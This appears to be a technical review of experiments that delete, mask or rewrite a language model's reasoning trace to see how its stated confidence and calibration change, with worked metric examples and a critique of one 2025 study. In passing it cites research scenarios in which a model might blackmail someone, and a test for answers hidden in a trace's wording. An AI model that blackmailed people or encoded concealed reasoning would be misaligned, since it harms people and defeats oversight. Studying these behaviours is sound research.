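# Which parts of a model's written reasoning drive its stated confidence: ablation experiments and their limits

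## Stated confidence, calibration and what it means to edit a reasoning trace

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out reasoning before they answer a question and then state how likely the answer is to be right. A user who cannot check every answer could use that number to decide which ones to check. Researchers test whether the number depends on the written reasoning by ablation, which means they remove, hide or alter one part of the reasoning, obtain the confidence again and measure the change. Most of the experiments on stated confidence date from 2025 and 2026, though the method is a little older.

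In an exchange of this kind, the question comes first, followed by the reasoning trace, the answer and the stated confidence. The reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought, is everything the model writes between the question and its final answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to write long traces. The model was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It brought up Solon, noted that his council had 400 members and moved on to Cleisthenes. It then raised Pericles as an alternative, ruled him out and answered Cleisthenes.

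A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the tokens before it. The stated confidence comes last, so it can depend on the reasoning trace, but it could also depend only on the question and the answer. The finished text doesn't show which happened, so researchers edit the trace and check whether the confidence changes.

### Getting a number out of the model

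The readout, the procedure for getting the model's confidence after an edit, takes several forms. Yoon and colleagues asked for one of ten verbal grades, from "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and scored each grade at the midpoint of its range, so "Almost certain" became 0.95. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, adapted that prompt so that each grade begins with a different token, which let them track the model's choice from the first token alone.

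Other experimenters ask for just a number, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to write percentages such as "61%", and Tian and colleagues later prompted a model for both numbers and phrases such as "highly likely".

A finer readout needs access to the model's token probabilities. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, asked vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) for a score from 0 to 10. Instead of taking the score the model wrote, they averaged over all the scores it might have written, each weighted by its probability:

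$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\, P(c)$$

Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to the score 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5. It writes 9, and μ is 0.83. After an edit, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model still writes 9, but μ has dropped to 0.79. An experimenter who reads only the written score would report that the edit had no effect.

These are probabilities of the confidence score. Answer-token likelihood is instead the probability the model assigns to the tokens of the answer. Papers sometimes call both "confidence", but a result about one may not hold for the other.

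### Calibration on ten answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The experiments repeatedly use three measures. Here, $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in its bin. A lower ECE means better calibration.

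$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better here too.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence does not separate right from wrong at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. With $N_1$ right and $N_0$ wrong answers:

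$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. In condition A, it states its confidence after its full reasoning trace. In condition B, it does so after a trace that an experimenter has edited. The answers are the same in both conditions, but the stated confidences differ.

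| Stated confidence | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In condition A, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the two answers at 0.95, which are both right. The gap is 0.15 at 0.85, 0.25 at 0.75 (one right out of two), 0.017 at 0.65 (two out of three) and 0.45 at 0.45. Weighting these gaps by each row's share of the answers (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1) gives an ECE of 0.140. In condition B, only two rows contain answers. Six answers have a gap of 0.05, and four have a gap of 0.40 because their stated confidence is 0.65 but only one of the four is right. This gives an ECE of 0.190.

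The squared errors add up to 1.545 in A and 1.405 in B, so the Brier scores are 0.155 and 0.141. For AUROC, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 17.5 of these pairs in A and 19.5 in B, counting each tie as half.

| | A | B | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.140 | 0.190 | worse |
| Brier score | 0.155 | 0.141 | better |
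| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.929 | better |

The edit made the model's confidence worse by ECE but not by the other two measures. Average confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.83 while accuracy stayed at 0.70, so the model became more overconfident. However, its confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These numbers are made up, but Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when they removed phrases such as "I think" from a model's traces.

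The damage in B is also mild. Someone who knew the model's record could read its 0.95 as 1.00 and its 0.65 as 0.25. That would bring ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.075, while the same correction in condition A lowers the Brier score only to 0.117. Ten answers are far too few to fit such corrections reliably. Still, an outsider can fix a bad ECE by remapping the stated confidences, but can't recover the information lost when a model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

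Changing the readout can worsen some measures and improve others without any edit to the trace. When Yoon and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write a bare probability instead of one of the ten grades, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184 and the Brier score from 0.157 to 0.202, while AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.806. With verbal grades but no numerical ranges beside them, ECE was 0.059. These differences are as large as many of the effects reported in ablation experiments, so comparing two papers with different readouts is nearly useless unless somebody has checked the readouts against each other.

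### The paths from trace to confidence

There are three routes by which the stated confidence can come about:

```
trace    →  stated confidence
trace    →  answer  →  stated confidence
question →  stated confidence      (bypassing the trace)
```

On the top route the model draws on the reasoning itself, for instance on the fact that it considered Pericles and had a reason to reject him. On the middle route the trace matters only because it led to a particular answer, and the model then judges the answer. The bottom route needs no trace at all. A model may have learned that it does well on questions about ancient Athens and badly on questions about minor league baseball, and state its confidence accordingly. (The question can also shape the answer without help from the trace, and the answer then shapes the confidence.)

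Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to output only a confidence grade, with no written reasoning to draw on. Its confidence still had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. This suggests that a model that does write a trace can bypass it entirely and still state a usable confidence.

Which routes an experiment captures depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Fix the question, and write $C(t, a)$ for the average confidence the model states after reading trace $t$ and answer $a$. Let $t'$ be the trace after the edit, with all later text left as it was. Let $t^*$ and $a^*$ be the trace and answer that result when the model rewrites everything after the edit. Then

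$$\text{direct effect} = C(t', a) - C(t, a)$$

$$\text{total effect} = C(t^*, a^*) - C(t, a)$$

The direct effect covers only the top route. The total effect also includes the edit's effects through the later reasoning and the answer.

Invented figures for the Athenian example show how much the direct and total effects can differ. The model states 0.90 confidence in Cleisthenes. An experimenter cuts the sentence that rules out Pericles, restores the original answer and gets 0.80, a direct effect of −0.10. The experimenter then lets the model continue from the cut. In half the runs it rules out Pericles again and states 0.90, and in the other half it answers Pericles and states 0.60. The average is 0.75, a total effect of −0.15, but half of the ratings in that average are for Pericles. A total effect on confidence therefore mixes any drop in confidence in the original answer with confidence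 in a different answer, so a careful experimenter also reports how often the answer changed.

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, and papers do not always use them for the same causal paths. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) changes the question and treats the trace as the mediator, so the direct effect bypasses the trace and the indirect effect goes through it. In ablation experiments on confidence, the experimenter changes the trace itself, and the direct effect is the change in stated confidence when the answer and the later text are held fixed.

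Each kind of edit leans towards one effect or the other:

| Edit | What the experimenter does | What the change in confidence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Takes out a passage and keeps the rest of the trace | The direct effect of the passage if the old answer goes back in. If the model answers afresh, the route through the answer comes in too, but not what the passage did to the later reasoning |
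| Truncate | Keeps the trace up to a cut and drops the rest | The direct effect of the dropped text if the old answer goes back in; its total effect if the model answers from the stub |
| Mask | Leaves the tokens in the input but stops later tokens from reading them | The direct effect if the block applies only to the confidence statement and the answer stays fixed; more than that if the model also writes its answer under the block |
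| Replace | Swaps a passage, or the whole trace, for other text | The direct effect of one text as against another if everything else stays; the total effect if the model writes on from the swap |
| Insert | Adds text that the model did not write | Usually the total effect of the added text, since the model usually writes on |

One kind of experiment in the deletion row measures neither of the two effects cleanly. The experimenter removes a passage, keeps the rest of the trace and lets the model answer again, but the later sentences still reflect the removed passage. For example, a trace may say "so it wasn't Pericles after all" when no earlier sentence mentions him any more. When Yang and colleagues cut traces at the model's own expressions of doubt, they avoided this problem by dropping everything after the cut and holding the original answer fixed, which gives a direct effect.

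*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) is the clearest example of insertion. The experimenters put a hint into the thinking section of three open reasoning models, let the models continue, and counted how often an expected element still appeared in the response, over 45,000 generations on 50 queries. Because the model itself writes everything after the hint, the experiment measures the hint's total effect, but on the content of the response rather than on confidence.

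The effect of an edit also depends on where the new text comes from. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences and sentences from other models hardly shifted a model's decisions in scenarios where it might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences the model itself produced on a second try at the same point shifted them more. A small effect from a sentence from another source may only mean that the model ignored it because it did not fit.

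### Accuracy, dependence and report

Papers on this topic tend to conflate three questions with separate answers: whether the stated confidence is accurate, whether it depends on the trace, and whether the trace reflects the model's internal uncertainty.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC measure how accurate stated confidence is, but they don't show whether it depends on the trace. Suppose the invented model from above states 0.70 for all ten answers. Its ECE is exactly zero, even though it uses neither the question nor the trace to set its confidence. Its AUROC of 0.5 reveals the problem, but AUROC can miss it if the model instead states 0.9 for questions that look easy and 0.5 for questions that look hard. If the model judges difficulty well, all three measures look respectable, even though the trace still contributes nothing. Yang and colleagues make this argument against judging confidence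 by ECE and AUROC alone, and one of their models supports it. After calibration training, its ECE had fallen to 0.081, yet its confidence was no lower when they hid its trace from it.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on its reasoning trace without being accurate. If a model lowered its confidence by ten points for every "maybe" in the trace, its confidence would depend heavily on the trace. But if the maybes were unrelated to its errors, these deductions would make its confidence less accurate.

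Editing the trace cannot by itself show whether stated confidence reports the model's internal uncertainty. That also requires a measure of uncertainty that does not come from the text, such as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on items where the stated confidence did little better than chance. The model contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not reflect. The trace may not reflect it either. A trace can sound certain when the activations point to a likely error, or be full of "wait, let me check" when they do not.

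Trace faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning produced the output, and it is mostly a matter of whether the output depends on the trace. If the stated confidence stays the same when the trace changes, the trace did not produce it. A change in confidence is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the confidence may also depend on factors that are not in the trace.

### Where the method comes from

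The usual edits go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study tested whether a model reaches its answer through its written reasoning, with a separate test for each of several reasons it might not. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards.

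One suspicion was that the model settles on its answer before it writes its reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. In the *early answering* test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence, asked for the answer immediately, and counted how often it matched the original. In the *adding mistakes* test, they had another model write a faulty version of one sentence, let the first model continue from there, and again compared the answers. The results varied widely by task. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, two of them school-level, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

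The extra tokens might also help merely by letting the model do more computation. The *filler tokens* test replaced the trace with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not rise. Finally, the model might encode useful information in its choice of words. In the *paraphrasing* test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the opening of the trace, the original model wrote the rest, and accuracy stayed about the same.

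Early answering and adding mistakes measure whether the answer changes, and filler tokens and paraphrasing measure accuracy, so none of them would detect a fall in stated confidence from 90% to 60% if the answer stayed the same. How much the model used its trace also had little to do with how much the trace helped, which is a warning for work on confidence too. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except the algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation, that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check the tests against.

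The tests are still used under the same names, but in altered form. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026), Resck, Sun and colleagues ran all four on open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 1,347 multiple-choice questions in each of eight languages.

| Test | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut after each sentence | Keep the first third |
| Adding mistakes | Make one sentence wrong; the model writes the rest anew | Turn one word into its antonym; the rest stays |
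| Filler tokens | Dots in place of the trace, at many lengths | Every character becomes a dot |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening; the model writes the rest | Reword the first three quarters; the model writes the rest |

In the 2023 version of the adding-mistakes test, the model could carry the error forward or correct it, so the test measured a total effect. The 2026 version leaves the later text unchanged and so measures a direct effect. The role of paraphrasing has changed too. Lanham and colleagues intended it to preserve the content, so that a changed answer would point to a hidden code in the wording. Resck and colleagues count it as damage, because their paraphrases altered much more of the text than intended and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the antonyms did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also changes the filler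 test, replacing the whole trace with a single "..." on the grounds that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

Resck and colleagues also measure the effect of an edit more finely than earlier work did. After each edit, they put the original answer back and compute its probability, which is $z$ before the edit and $z'$ after it. They report the drop $z - z'$, the relative drop $\log z - \log z'$ (their main measure), and whether another option has become more probable than the original answer. Falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.50 to 0.41 are both drops of 0.09, but the second is about twice as large on the relative measure.

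On questions of knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, changing one word to its antonym moved the probability of the answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. Mathematics and logic questions showed no such overall trend. Resck and colleagues propose that a model relies on its trace when it cannot recall the answer. The evidence for this has two weaknesses. The models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, against 97% in English. On stricter subsets of the data, the contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions also shrinks to a quarter or a half of its size and in most cases loses significance. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the 2023 results, where the algebra problems that the model could rarely solve without reasoning showed the most dependence. If it also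 holds for stated confidence, which this study did not test, then an ablation on trivia questions will tend to show less dependence than the same ablation on questions the model has to work out.

Resck and colleagues call $z$ the model's confidence in its answer, but it is an answer-token likelihood. Its median in their data before any edit was 1.00 to two decimals. This is expected, because a trace nearly always names the answer in its last sentences, as Lanham and colleagues noted, and once the model has written "so the correct choice is B", B is almost certain to come next. If asked to grade its confidence in words, the same model might well choose "Likely".

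## Removing hedges, detours and talk about confidence from the trace

Yoon and colleagues ran their ablation to explain their earlier finding that reasoning models, trained to write long traces before answering, stated more accurate confidence than ordinary chat models from the same families. The ablation concerns stated confidence rather than answer-token likelihood.

### Reasoning models against their counterparts

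Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with four non-reasoning counterparts, all of about 32 billion parameters. For instance, they compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from the same family. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA (factual questions with only one reading) mostly test recall. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice exams. Across the resulting 36 comparisons, they report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33.

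The recall sets are more telling because reasoning does little to help a model remember a fact. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its counterpart got similar shares of the questions right (72.7% and 71.8%), but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its counterpart. Another reasoning model, GLM-Z1, was seven percentage points less accurate than its counterpart on NonambigQA but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), so better answers can't explain its advantage on those two measures.

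Part of the difference comes from how the models use the scale. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers one of the top two grades. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B spread its grades more widely, though it also rarely went below 0.55.

The count of 33 is slightly too high. Yoon and colleagues discuss three exceptions, all losses in AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but the full ECE figures in their appendix contain a fourth. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which they later ablated, had an ECE of 0.105, higher than its counterpart's 0.094.

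A more awkward problem is that two of the other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on, have main results that are identical to the third decimal on all six sets in the first version of the paper, from May 2025. Two different models would hardly ever produce identical results, so one of the rows is probably a copying error, and six of the 36 comparisons are unreliable until someone checks them. Losing the Qwen3 comparison would matter because it tests the same model with thinking on and off. However, Yoon and colleagues also ran Qwen3 with other readouts. With verbal grades and no numerical ranges beside them, thinking lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, so the general finding still looks sound.

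### How the researchers edited the traces

The prompt asked the model to reason towards an answer, then reason about how much confidence the answer deserved, then give a grade. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B usually skipped the second step, so Yoon and colleagues stopped it at the end of its reasoning, added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" and let it continue. The "original" condition of the ablation includes this prompted passage, so it doesn't quite match what the model writes on its own.

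For the ablation, they used the model's traces on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. To remove confidence reasoning, they kept only the text before the added sentence. To remove hedges, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the trace without phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". They gave it three worked examples and instructed it to keep every logical step, even mistaken or redundant ones, and every occurrence of the word "Wait". To remove non-linear reasoning (the detours), they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the trace as a short, direct path to the answer, without alternatives, second thoughts or backtracking.

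R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then read the edited trace and gave an answer and a grade. In another condition, the researchers removed the trace entirely by closing the model's reasoning before it began. Because the model answered afresh each time, the results include any effect the edits had on the answer. That effect was probably small, since none of the three edits changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point on either set, although equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model gave the same answers.

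The researchers also read 100 traces for each type of edit. Four of the traces edited to remove confidence reasoning still contained explicit reasoning about the model's own confidence. Of the traces edited to remove hedges, 91 had none left and stayed true to the rest of the original. All 100 linear traces kept only what supported the answer and stayed true to the original.

The paper illustrates these edits by printing one trace in all its versions. The question is which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. The trace links the order to Denmark, raises the possibility that it belongs elsewhere, mentions British and Canadian orders, brings up Sweden and Norway, and correctly settles on Denmark. A dash in the table means that the passage was removed.

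| Confidence reasoning removed | Hedges removed as well | Rewritten as a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| "But I'm not entirely sure." | – | – |
| "Wait, maybe it's from another country." | the same | – |
| "the Order of the Elephant might be one of them" | "the Order of the Elephant is one of them" | – |
| "I don't recall any orders named Elephant from those countries." | "there are no orders named Elephant from those countries" | – |
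| "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure" | – | – |

The left-hand column is supposed to contain no reasoning about confidence, yet the model still writes there that it is fairly confident, that it has no direct knowledge, and that it might be mixing up two orders. The trace about the Athenian reformer has a similar passage, in which the model is "pretty confident" because the fact is well known. Those are the only two traces that the paper gives in full. Either the researchers happened to pick unusual examples, or their count of four in 100 uses a narrow definition of reasoning about confidence. So the first edit tests only the prompted passage at the end, not the comments about confidence that the model makes unprompted along the way.

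The middle column has problems too. It still contains a "maybe", which is minor. More seriously, GPT-4.1 changed the model's failure to recall a Swedish or Norwegian Order of the Elephant into a statement that none exists, which adds a factual claim as well as removing the doubt.

### The results

| Trace | TriviaQA accuracy | NonambigQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier | NonambigQA Brier | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA AUROC |
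|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.491 | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.241 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| No confidence reasoning | 0.722 | 0.494 | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.247 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| No non-linear reasoning | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.179 | 0.320 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.457 | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.365 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

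Yoon and colleagues conclude that detours matter most, because removing them worsened all three measures on both sets. In their view, talk about confidence matters little and hedges are a mixed case.

None of these columns gives the stated confidence, which would show most directly whether the trace matters. But we can estimate its average, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. On NonambigQA, average confidence was therefore at most 0.494 + 0.187 = 0.68 for the traces without confidence reasoning. If the linear traces left the model overconfident at every grade, which seems likely, their average was 0.500 + 0.341 = 0.84. The same calculations for TriviaQA give at most 0.79 for the traces without confidence reasoning and 0.89 for the linear traces. On that assumption, average confidence rose by at least 16 points on NonambigQA and 10 on TriviaQA, while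 accuracy barely changed. The experiment may have other problems, but this model did not set its confidence from the question and the answer alone.

### Why removing hedges made one measure worse and another better

Without hedges, ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.109 while AUROC improved to 0.837, the best in the table. Yoon and colleagues found that the model now gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.65. Its answers at 0.95 were generally right and those at 0.65 generally wrong.

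If the model used only those two grades, the published accuracy, ECE and AUROC fit a split in which about 62% of the answers got 0.95, with 94% of those right, and the rest got 0.65, with only 38% of those right. This split implies a Brier score of 0.152, close to the reported 0.154. On this estimate, the top grade was almost perfectly calibrated, and nearly all of the ECE came from the lower grade, where the model rated its answers as likely to be right but most were wrong.

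Using only two grades can't fully explain the rise in AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837, although Yoon and colleagues attribute it to that. When a model merges several grades into one, pairs of answers that had different grades become ties, and a tie counts only half. Merging therefore lowers AUROC unless at least half of those pairs were in the wrong order. In the original condition they mostly weren't, since accuracy tracked confidence closely for all grades above 0.6. The model must therefore have sorted the answers differently and better.

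Perhaps the model sorted right answers from wrong ones better without the hedges because they are mostly noise. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B hedged about a dozen times before correctly answering "Denmark", and if it hedges that much when it is right, hedging is a poor sign that it is wrong. With the hedges removed, the model may have relied more on something more useful, such as whether the trace included a definite reason for the answer.

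Another explanation is that the information came from GPT-4.1, which can answer many trivia questions itself. It had to decide how to rephrase each uncertain sentence. If it tended to write a flat assertion when it recognised the answer as right and something more neutral when it didn't, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could have inferred from the wording which answers were likely to be right. The sentence about Sweden and Norway shows how this could happen. Yoon and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to fix factual errors, and accuracy did not rise, so it evidently wasn't correcting many answers, but a difference in tone would be enough to convey what it knew. Deleting hedges by a fixed rule, without a second model, would largely settle whether this happened.

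Uncertainty about the cause doesn't invalidate the result, but it does make "hedges help calibration" too simple a reading. The hedges lowered ECE by keeping the model's average confidence down, and they may also have made its confidence differ less between right and wrong answers.

### The choice of baseline

Yoon and colleagues compare each edited trace with the original. But both of GPT-4.1's rewrites start from the trace in the second row of the table, which already lacks the prompted passage about confidence. The rewrites therefore lack that passage as well as whatever GPT-4.1 removed. Nothing in the paper indicates that the model wrote a new confidence passage after the rewrites. If it didn't, the second row is the fairer baseline.

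Compared with the second row, removing the detours still raises ECE a great deal, from 0.063 to 0.161 on TriviaQA and from 0.187 to 0.341 on NonambigQA. But AUROC on NonambigQA now rises from 0.718 to 0.728, so it is no longer true that all three measures got worse on both sets. By this comparison, straightening the trace made the model much more overconfident but had no clear effect on how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

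There is a further complication, which happens to favour Yoon and colleagues. The instructions for the linear rewrite told GPT-4.1 to remove hedges too. The linear traces therefore differ from the second row in two respects, and the hedge-free traces are the closer match for anyone who wants to know what the detours add. Treating the rows as a sequence, in which each step takes out something more, gives the following changes:

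| Step | TriviaQA ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the confidence reasoning | +0.021 | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.008 | +0.006 | −0.031 |
| Then remove the hedges | +0.046 | −0.012 | +0.074 | +0.075 | +0.016 | +0.066 |
| Then remove the detours | +0.052 | +0.025 | −0.103 | +0.079 | +0.057 | −0.056 |
| Then remove the rest | −0.011 | +0.027 | −0.045 | +0.018 | +0.045 | −0.110 |

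The third step makes all six figures worse. AUROC on NonambigQA rises slightly overall because removing the hedges raises it by 0.066 and removing the detours lowers it by 0.056. So the claim that detours help the model separate right from wrong answers holds, but Yoon and colleagues didn't make the comparison that supports it.

The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.1 made the linear version from the trace with hedges rather than from the hedge-free version, and it may have removed hedges more thoroughly in one rewrite than in the other. If some of GPT-4.1's knowledge leaked into the hedge-free traces, their AUROC is also too high, and the loss in the third step is too large by the same amount.

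### One-sided traces

Even compared with the version without hedges, the linear rewrite changes the content of the reasoning as well as its structure. Yoon and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be concise and to keep only the details that directly support the final answer. In the trace about the Order of the Elephant, the version with hedges is about 255 words long, the one without them about 180, and the linear one about 60. The only remaining claims are that the order is associated with Denmark, that people mention it in connection with the Danish royal family or state honours, and that it is therefore Denmark's highest order. The linear version omits Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, along with every sign that the model had trouble remembering.

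The hand check can't detect this, because the researchers counted a linear trace as good only if everything left in it supported the answer, so a score of 100 out of 100 confirms that the traces are one-sided.

The linear traces might raise confidence because they have lost the counter-evidence. Anyone who read only the reasons for an answer would become more confident in it, so this would be a sensible response to the text. On TriviaQA, the linear traces gave an ECE no better than having no trace (0.161 against 0.150). This fits the explanation, because three sentences that favour an answer whether or not it is right are a poor basis for judging it.

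Yoon and colleagues could reply that removing the alternatives necessarily removes the counter-evidence, because considering an alternative means writing down something that might count against the answer. That is true, but they conclude that exploring and backtracking improve calibration, and a rewritten trace could keep the counter-evidence without either behaviour. It could state directly that the order seems Danish, that no British or Canadian order has this name, and that the model recalls none from Sweden or Norway either. If confidence after this trace were as well calibrated as after the original, the improvement would come from the evidence rather than the backtracking. The experiment leaves this possibility open, whether or not it is the likelier outcome.

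Length is another candidate. Models tend to write more when they are struggling, so a trace's length helps predict whether the answer is right. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length alone separated right from wrong answers on the MATH-500 mathematics problems with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models tested, including those without reasoning training. GPT-4.1 shortened every trace to a few sentences, which presumably removed most of this signal.

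Length might not have been a very useful signal here. The same researchers found that, of the signals they measured, length transferred worst to other kinds of questions, losing between 0.079 and 0.220 of AUROC. *U-Space* (2026) likewise reports that right and wrong answers overlap substantially in length. These results show that an outsider could predict correctness from length, but they don't show that the model uses length when it picks a grade. Yoon and colleagues also found that making traces longer did not reliably improve calibration, so length alone is probably not the explanation, though it could be part of it.

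A last difference is that the linear traces are in GPT-4.1's words. A sham edit, in which GPT-4.1 rewrites the trace but leaves hedges, detours and length alone, would show how much the rewording itself matters. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) used something close to this for another purpose, having a model reword each step of a trace separately while preserving its claims. Without a sham edit, some unknown part of both the hedge effect and the detour effect could come from GPT-4.1's wording.

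### Are the effects larger than chance?

Yoon and colleagues give no error bars for the ablation, but they report in an appendix how much the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B vary when the questions change. They drew five new samples of 1,000 questions from each set and calculated standard deviations. On TriviaQA, these were 0.014 for ECE, 0.006 for the Brier score and 0.019 for AUROC. On NonambigQA, they were 0.021 for ECE, 0.010 for the Brier score and 0.009 for AUROC.

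These figures describe a single condition, whereas an ablation compares two conditions on the same questions. If σ is the standard deviation of one score and ρ is the correlation between the two scores across samples, and if both conditions vary equally, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

A sample that happens to be hard will usually worsen both scores, so their correlation ρ should be positive and much of the noise should cancel in the difference. Nobody outside the project can calculate how much cancels, because the published deviations are not paired. Setting ρ to zero gives cautious estimates of the noise of about 0.020, 0.008 and 0.027 for the three measures on TriviaQA, and 0.030, 0.014 and 0.013 on NonambigQA.

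By that standard, the effect of confidence reasoning is mostly indistinguishable from noise. Five of the six changes are about one standard deviation or smaller. The exception is the fall in AUROC on NonambigQA, which is more than two standard deviations, but another result in the appendix suggests caution there too. When Yoon and colleagues had the model sample its words at random, as its developers recommend, instead of always taking the most likely one, its AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.749 to 0.716, almost exactly as much as when they removed the confidence reasoning. On TriviaQA, the same change in decoding moved ECE to 0.070 and AUROC to 0.767, again about as far as the ablation did.

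The effects of the other edits are less likely to be noise. Removing hedges raised AUROC by nearly three standard deviations on TriviaQA and by five on NonambigQA, and it raised ECE by more than two on both. Removing the detours from hedge-free traces worsened every measure by at least two and a half standard deviations. But compared with the trace without confidence reasoning, the linear version's changes in AUROC (−0.029 and +0.010) are within the noise, which makes that claim depend heavily on the baseline.

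Five samples give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the edited traces may well vary more than the original ones. A paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions and recalculates both conditions on each new sample, would improve this experiment without further runs of the model.

### Adding slow thinking to models that lack it

Yoon and colleagues also tried the opposite of an ablation. Without changing the training of three non-reasoning models, they prompted them with examples of what they call "slow thinking" to imitate. The examples were three random traces, detours included, that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written for other TriviaQA questions.

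| Model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

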